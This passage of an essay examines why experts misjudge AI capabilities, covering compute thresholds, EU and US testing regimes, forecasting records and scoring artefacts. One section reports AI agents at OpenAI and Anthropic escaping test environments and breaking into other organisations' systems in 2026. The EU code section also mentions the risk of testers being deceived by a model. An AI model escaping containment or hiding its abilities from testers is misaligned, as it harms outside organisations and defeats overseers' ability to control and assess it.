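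Kaplan's main subject was a different proposed limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that this measure doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. Some of the OpenAI models in his comparison, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much it can miss:

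| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores on the index differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third on the index. A compute threshold is better than a cap on loss in this respect if it includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, as the EU's does. Kaplan also warned that a cap on loss could push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

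### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended them as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure, but capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

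I find this defence convincing for notification but much less so for exemption. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, the regulator can examine it and the error results in some paperwork, but the regulator may never examine a capable model that falls below it.

Raising a threshold makes the second error more likely, but leaving it unchanged means that it covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. The drafters of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement collected in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the threshold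 might soon stop fitting the Act's definition, which concerns the most advanced models.

### What the EU's code asks of testers

The Commission published that code in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but they may choose another way, and Meta declined to sign. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses the errors that testers had made since 2020.

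Signatories must test their models with elicitation that is at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers must reduce the risks of missing a capability and of being deceived by the model. The suggested methods include more computation per answer, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts, and they cover nearly every method that had overturned an earlier result.

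The code also sets a standard for how hard testers must try. They have to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and also test it the way they expect ordinary customers to use it. What the first requirement involves depends heavily on which misusers they have in mind. A tester worried about a lone amateur might reasonably use an ordinary chat product. Matching a well-funded criminal group, which could spend months building a scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts, would cost far more. The company has to decide which of these adversaries its risk scenario involves, and choosing a less capable one makes the test cheaper.

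Companies had adopted some of these practices by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For some tests concerning biological and similar weapons, Anthropic also reported how often the model succeeded at least once in five attempts.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless they cannot find a qualified one or their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Companies establish that similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores. This could again lead them to underestimate a model, because two models may score alike in a weak test setup and differ widely in a good one, as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo did in Naptime.

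### What the Commission can enforce

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

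Its first case concerns what models did while their makers were testing them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient and asked for more, including on external evaluation. By early December, the Office was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

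Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. California's SB 53 had a similar gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's incident, which state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake. Here lawmakers do seem to have assumed, questionably, that a model becomes a public concern mainly when a company releases it. But that assumption is about where harm occurs, and they could have made it while rating the models' abilities very highly.

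Another open question is who should supervise the programs around a model. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating how to divide supervision between the AI Office and national authorities when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. This matters for elicitation because an agent's scaffold is part of the system rather than the model.

### Models the US government sees first

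In 2026 the United States moved from relying on reporting thresholds to seeking early access to models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

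Early access avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because officials can judge a model by what it does instead of by how much training it had. But their judgement is only as good as their tests, and the public knows very little about them. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not release information about the framework.

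The government had disclosed more about earlier tests. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published joint reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that described the tasks and results. Without comparable details for 2026, outsiders can't tell whether officials use good scaffolds, how many attempts they allow or whether the model refused some of the tasks. Thirty days is more than enough time to build an agent like the one an entrant in Palisade's contest built in 17 hours, but too short to repeat Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial.

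## How often experts err, and in which direction

People retell stories of experts misjudging AI because the experts were wrong, so a collection of these stories cannot show how often experts err. Underestimates are also easier to expose than overestimates, because one success refutes the claim that a model can't do something, while failed attempts rarely refute the claim that it can. Suppose experts make 50 underestimates and 50 overestimates. If other people expose 40% of the underestimates but only 10% of the overestimates, the public record will contain 20 underestimates and 5 overestimates.

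Selection can also make forecasters look too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of them. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, were too optimistic. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary forecasters.

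Better evidence comes from asking many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Most such studies are about future models, and only a few show anything about how well experts know existing ones.

### Old tasks in a survey about the future

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about future progress in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Each respondent considered four of 39 tasks and estimated when AI could feasibly do each one. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

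Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from 2016, including any they thought AI had already achieved. A respondent who knew that a public model could do one of these tasks should have answered zero years. The old tasks therefore indirectly test what researchers believed about existing systems.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the years in which AI arguably achieved some of the tasks, next to the dates that researchers had forecast in 2016:

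| Task | Achieved | Forecast in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms like quicksort | 2021 | 2026 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |

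In October 2023, the respondents' combined forecast still gave each of the five tasks even odds of becoming feasible by 2028. They gave a similar date for AI matching a typical person at transcribing noisy and accented speech. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-recognition model available for anyone to download since September 2022, could arguably do that already.

The history essay is the clearest example. It had to earn high grades and pass a plagiarism detector, and any teacher could have tried this with GPT-4 in the seven months before the survey. The other tasks leave more room for disagreement. In the full description of the Python task, the system gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A model trained on thousands of quicksort programs can write one without learning anything from the examples. For the factual questions, the system had to answer "any"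 easily googled question better than an expert with internet access, and GPT-4 still made up facts. A strict reader could reasonably have denied that GPT-4 met these standards, but it would have been harder to deny that a leading lab could meet them within a year.

The wording of the questions also points people towards future dates. The AI Impacts questionnaire (2022) asks how many years "will pass" before machines can do certain jobs. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) quotes a similar question about how many years it will be until each task becomes feasible.

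A further objection concerns the statistics. Grace and colleagues converted each person's three answers into a smooth curve called a gamma distribution, where F(t) is the chance that a task becomes feasible within t years. A gamma curve always starts at F(0) = 0, so it can't express the belief that AI has already done the task. It can rise very steeply, however, and averaging the curves limits the distortion. If a share s of respondents have curves that jump to 100% almost at once, and G(t) is the average curve of everyone else, the combined forecast reaches 50% when:

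s + (1 − s) × G(t) = 0.5

If 40% of respondents thought a task was already feasible, the combined forecast would reach 50% as soon as the others gave it a one-in-six chance. If half of the respondents thought so, the combined date would be practically the day of the survey. A date several years away therefore suggests that most respondents did not think the task was feasible yet.

That conclusion doesn't hold for half of the sample. Those respondents gave the chance that a task would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, rather than dates. Someone who thought GPT-4 already wrote good essays would answer 100% for all three. A curve that reaches 50% in the fifth year fits those answers just as well as one that reaches it the next day, so the fitted date for that person is almost meaningless.

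Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found other problems with the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. In one bad fit, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve gave it 99.98%. Using curves that match every answer changed the combined results very little, but Adamczewski tested this on questions about automating jobs and all human tasks, where the dates are decades away. A two-year error hardly matters for those dates, but it could change whether a forecast treats an essay-writing machine as something that already exists.

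The survey suggests that many researchers hadn't kept up with what public models could do, but it can't show how many. Counting the zero-year answers for the history essay among respondents who gave dates could settle the question, because a count doesn't require fitting a curve.

### Errors in both directions

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counted 10 of the survey's 32 tasks as achieved by February 2023. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the surveyed researchers had been reasonably well calibrated overall, but language and programming advanced faster than they expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. They had expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, and none had done so when Asterisk compiled its list. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the survey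 rounds, and for 15 of them researchers gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

Question wording affects forecasts enough to hide a modest bias. In 2023, respondents who gave dates gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. Those who gave probabilities for set years put the even chance 34 years away. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, respondents gave a date about 70 years later, though the two events sound almost identical. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi suggested that some people may expect society to keep at least one job for humans, which would explain the gap even if respondents weren't confused about AI.

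Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the sampling in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% of the researchers they contacted in 2023 took part, on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and the invitation did not mention risk. But she writes that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The respondents were experts in AI, but few had any special skill at forecasting.

### A quiz about a single model

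In 2023 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher then at Google, built a more direct test of what people knew about an existing system. Visitors to his website read a question, stated how likely they thought GPT-4 was to answer it correctly, and then saw its answer. The questions ranged from simple facts to requests for small programs.

The quiz used log loss, which rewards people for knowing how much they know:

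penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Someone who answers 50% to every question, which takes no knowledge of GPT-4, gets an average penalty of 0.69. Someone who is 90% confident every time but right on only 70% of the questions gets 0.76. The second person does worse despite knowing quite a lot about GPT-4, because each confident mistake carries a penalty of 2.3.

A poor score doesn't show whether a player overestimated or underestimated GPT-4. A wrong prediction made with 90% confidence gets the same penalty whether the player expected GPT-4 to succeed or fail. To tell whether players underestimated GPT-4 overall, one could compare the average probability they gave with the share of questions it answered correctly. If players gave an average of 55% and GPT-4 got 70% right, they would have underestimated it. Even then, the result would depend on which questions Carlini chose,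 and writers naturally prefer questions with surprising answers. The players also chose to take the quiz, so they were not a representative group of experts.

The format is still the best available for the purpose, because the model already exists, the questions are specific, and anyone can run them. A version with randomly drawn tasks and a recruited panel of experts would measure what the AI Impacts surveys show only incidentally.

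### Forecasts of test scores, 2021 to 2025

Forecasts of future progress have left a much fuller record. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores on two tests by June 2022. One was MATH, the competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues had thought would need impossibly large models. The other was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

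| Test | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters predicted a MATH score of 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The size and even the direction of their error depended on a single paper, Google's Minerva, published on June 29, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, so two days earlier the forecast would have looked too high. The MMLU forecast was also too low, so unlucky timing probably doesn't fully explain the MATH error.

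Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the superforecasters. When they predicted about 50% on MATH by 2025, he was surprised and doubted that his own range would have gone so high. But he adjusted quickly, and the forecasts he made a year later for July 2023 were close. They were slightly too high on MATH, where the result landed at the 41st percentile of his range, and slightly too low on MMLU, where it landed at the 66th.

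In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated long-term dangers and also answered short-term questions whose deadlines have since passed. When the institute scored four questions about AI benchmarks in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. One question was whether AI would achieve a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, and AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

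Forecasters in a later survey did much better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked several hundred people to predict that year's AI results. Their median forecasts for most benchmark scores were close, and some were a little too high. But they expected leading AI companies to earn only about half as much as they did. The participants followed AI closely enough to volunteer, and they were forecasting one year ahead rather than three, which left less time for surprises.

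The largest errors concerned research mathematics. In a 2024 version of the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that researchers expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of a top journal. They expected it to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for such a solution, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey question ruled out human help after the problem had been set,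 so it is debatable how well these cases fit, but human help can hardly explain the 28-year gap between the median forecast and the apparent solution.

### A record that already existed

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure for any model by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

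On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year and was within 20 minutes of the experts'. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months if measured from 1.5 hours, but growth of only 10% over almost eight months if measured from 3.1 hours.

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, a month before May 8 and thirteen days before the survey opened. The record for the year being forecast had therefore probably more than doubled before any panelist answered. Of the panel's published forecasts, this one comes closest to underestimating an existing system.

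This is still a mixed case. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so most panelists could not have tried it, and METR had not published a measurement. The question also asked about the best model of the whole year. A panelist who guessed 3.4 hours may have expected Mythos to score 2 hours and a later model to do better, or may not have considered Mythos at all. The new record had already proved the public's median too low, though it was still below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. But by October, Todd thought six hours by the end of the year looked on track.

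### Two forecasters grade themselves

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on January 14. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours. This task length, called the time horizon, had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would reach just under 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40.

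In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that her forecast from seven weeks earlier looked much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. She now guessed that models would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra acknowledged that the new figure was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had almost run out of hard enough tasks. Only 19 should take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once and four reliably. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets are not strictly comparable, but Cotra's January median may prove closer than her March revision. In any case, she misjudged how capable the next model would be, while her estimate of Opus 4.5 remained about right.

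Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. He later joined the LEAP panel, and in October 2026 he checked his forecasts:

| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
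| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | on track |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | possibly too high |

Two of his five formal forecasts missed, both because he expected slower progress than occurred. Most panelists expected even lower scores on the two tests. They also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic together would reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

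In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were too optimistic, but he estimates that what they expected to take six months usually took six to eighteen. Many readers thought the scenario *AI 2027* was wildly aggressive, but events moved at 70 to 90% of the speed it predicted.

Not every result supports Todd's title. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Some of his most striking results also come from tests that models mastered soon after he made his forecasts, and a writer looking back is likely to remember those results first.

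### Overestimates of tools and test results

Experts have also greatly overestimated how much existing systems help people. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Economists and machine-learning experts who had not taken part were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

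This is a clear overestimate, since the forecasts had recorded dates, the tools were already on sale, and the trial measured the result. But it concerns how much the models helped people, not what they could do alone. The participants knew their own code extremely well, which left less for a model to add, and some had little practice with Cursor. The result would not apply to a beginner writing a small program from scratch.

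METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. This time programmers from the original trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR warned that these figures were probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they might have to work without AI, and many who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the people and tasks that benefited most were the most likely to be missing. The original participants' estimates may have been wrong for the tools of early 2025 but nearly right for those available a year later.

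A different kind of overestimate came from comparing an AI system with people. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this figure appeared to come from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July, so scores are lower than average.

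Martínez placed GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time. Among only those who passed, the people a client might hire, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. He also questioned the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. GPT-4's reported score would still have been enough to pass, but OpenAI's choice of comparison group had made a fairly ordinary result look outstanding.

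### Hours on a benchmark, minutes at work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam extended the same complaint to time horizons, the main measure of AI progress. He compared horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

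Naam's benchmark estimate for the strongest model available on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because this second comparison sets the strongest model from any company against models that may be weaker. Naam also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

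Critics raised three objections, which Naam lists in an addendum. One is that he converted these models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours instead of using METR's own measurements. The conversion becomes less accurate as tasks get longer, because METR has few very long tasks to check it against.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't test this until Anthropic releases comparable data, which Naam points out it has not done. He also criticises Anthropic for making METR remove the most important evidence from a report on Anthropic's research.

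Impossible tasks could matter more than the choice of model. Real work includes confused requests and experiments that cannot succeed. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, a perfect worker could not reach 80% at any task length. Test designers remove such tasks, so a benchmark and a workplace could give very different horizons for the same model.

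Naam's figures are strong evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can leave a model alone for three working days. They are weaker evidence that the model can't do the work, because it may fail when nobody has told it where the data is or what the result is for, and a better setup could supply that information. The benchmark is closer to a measure of capacity and the company data to a measure of ordinary use, so people will overestimate the system if they expect benchmark results in ordinary use, and underestimate it if they treat the company data as the limit of what it can do.

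### Direction, size and kind of expert

Since 2021, forecasts of AI scores in language, programming and mathematics have mostly been too low. These misses are not independent, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics, and a forecaster who failed to foresee a single acceleration would have guessed too low on all four. Forecasts about robots, and about how much time AI saves experienced programmers, have been too optimistic.

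The errors vary too much in size for an average to be useful. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts was nearly perfect, while the surveys were wrong by decades about research mathematics. Long-range forecasts allow larger errors than short-range ones, and when models master a test within a year, a forecast that expects progress slightly too late can miss the score by a huge number of points.

No profession has consistently made better predictions than the others. A machine-learning professor expected less of AI than superforecasters did in 2021, specialists did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and in the spring of 2026 superforecasters expected slightly more than experts did. Biology specialists underestimated how well models would do on a written test but overestimated how well beginners using models would do in a laboratory. The direction of experts' errors seems to depend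 more on what they are predicting than on who they are.

We know much less about how often experts underestimate systems that are already in use. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that it happens, and the LEAP panel came close to a clear example, but the developer trial and the bar exam are better documented, and both show overestimation. None of these studies asked a representative group of experts what a named public model could do and then tested the model with good elicitation. Poor elicitation can make a model score below its actual ability, so a panel that underestimated the model could appear to be right.

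## Why the errors recur

Selective retelling makes underestimates look more common than they are, but it can't explain how GPT-4 Turbo went from almost no points to a perfect score on the same security tests. Six causes help to explain such gaps and the judgements people base on them:

| Cause | Error it can produce |
|---|---|
| The test puts obstacles in the model's way | Underestimate |
| The scoring misjudges the answers | Either |
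| People infer too much from a few answers | Either |
| People judge by old or weaker models | Almost always an underestimate |
| Testers stop searching too soon | Underestimate, or either if they want a particular result |
| Training has hidden an ability | Underestimate |

### Tests that get in the way

A test of one ability also requires a model to do other things, such as interpret the question, write in a fixed format and stay within a length limit. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether these demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones.

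Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, on four skills, and measured each skill in two ways. On reasoning problems, the model had to write the answer in one test, and in the other it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. For word prediction and grammar, they asked the model a question in one test and read its probabilities directly in the other, as Hu had done in the earlier dispute about grammar.

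The less demanding method generally gave better results, and on three of the four skills its advantage was larger for smaller models. On the fourth, the type of problem with the coat, the trend was not statistically significant. The advantage also changed little with size in one family of models, Pythia. When Hu and Frank tested copies of a single model saved at different points in its training, the less demanding method detected its abilities earlier.

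Guessing could explain part of this. A model that can't work out the coat's price will almost never write "$1.50", but it will pick that answer over "$3" about half the time. It would therefore do better on the less demanding version without any hidden ability. This objection doesn't apply to grammar, where guessing scores 50% on both versions, or to word prediction. The grammar trend was only just significant (p = 0.046), but the evidence from word prediction was stronger (p = 0.005).

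A setup that helps a strong model can be too demanding for a weak one. Naptime's tools, for example, barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance.

Larger models also have format problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion weights did better than models with at least 70 billion. Hakim suspected that the larger models made errors by writing too much. Seven models then answered those problems again with instructions to be brief, such as using fewer than 50 words in mathematics.

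Brevity raised the larger models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the smaller models' accuracy from 84.4% to 81.3%. On two of the five tests, including GSM8K, the larger models overtook the smaller ones. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, brevity did not narrow the gap.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because Hakim had chosen these problems because the larger models did poorly on them. Almost any change of wording would probably have fixed some of those failures. A second new prompt that did not mention length would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. Still, chain of thought had improved scores in 2022 by making models write more, and this result is a useful reminder that no single format works best for every model on every problem.

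Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found the same thing when they trained existing models to reason in Greek. All 12 retrained versions they checked did worse than the original on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 percentage points, and they seemed to have forgotten something during the training. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked 300 of the questions again and told the models to reply with only a letter, the retrained versions scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

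A lead of 1.7 points on 300 questions is a difference of five questions, so it is safest to conclude only that the deficit disappeared. The letter-only format also did not help on every test. On a logic test with three possible answers, it reduced the original model's score to 29.6%, which is worse than guessing.

Their work also shows that a length limit can be unfair without anyone noticing. A Greek word takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as an English one in these models, so a limit that allows 1,000 words of English reasoning allows only about 420 in Greek. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran into a similar limit in the middle of its proofs at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

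Obstacles like these lower a model's score, so they lead only to underestimates when people judge a single model. When people compare models, the same obstacles can also make a competing model look too good, as Hakim's original prompts did for the smaller models.

### Scores that hide partial success

Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then the chance for one step raised to the tenth power:

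| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily in the middle column, but in the last column it seems to learn almost nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. With 100 such tasks, a model that gets 60% of the steps right has a 55% chance of completing none, and a tester could easily conclude that it has no ability.

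In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic to challenge the popular idea that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Wei, Tay and colleagues had described such abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Schaeffer's group suspected that many of these sudden jumps came from how the models were scored.

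"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Counting only completely correct answers made the ability seem to appear suddenly in the larger models. Counting how many changes it would take to correct each answer showed steady improvement in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance at getting the whole answer right.

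Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench appeared under two measures, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. How strong this evidence is depends on how many of the tasks used those two measures.

The main reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same collection of text and compared them by pretraining loss. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

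Du and colleagues then rescored the MMLU answers by the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, but the threshold was still there. The Brier score, another gradual measure, did improve before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models had learned anything about the questions. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. With four options, a model that is certain of one picked at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the correct option.

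*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier survey, adds that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The average over many runs can therefore look smooth even when each run changes abruptly.

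That dispute is about differences between models, which matter mostly for forecasting. For a model that already exists, the table shows that a new prompt that raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 90% more than triples the share of tasks the model completes. Simple prompt changes can produce such large gains partly because the model was already close to succeeding. Some of the Tower of Hanoi failures in Apple's study may also have come from models that were close to succeeding.

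Giving partial credit can lead to the opposite error. A program that is 90% correct but does not run is of little use to someone who needs a working one, so a score of 90% would overstate what the model can deliver.

Scoring mistakes can also understate or overstate a model's ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their scoring program took the last option a model mentioned as its answer. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong, the program marked it on the last option it rejected. This penalised wordy models, and on one set of questions it exaggerated the benefit of the Greek training by 29.8 points. The program also misread Greek numbers, which use points and commas the opposite way from English. It read 17.500 (17,500 in English) as 17.5 and marked correct answers wrong. It read 3,5 (3.5 in English) as 35, which could have made a wrong answer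 count as correct.

### What people infer from a few answers

Nobody can ask a model every possible question, so people try a few and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these generalisations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

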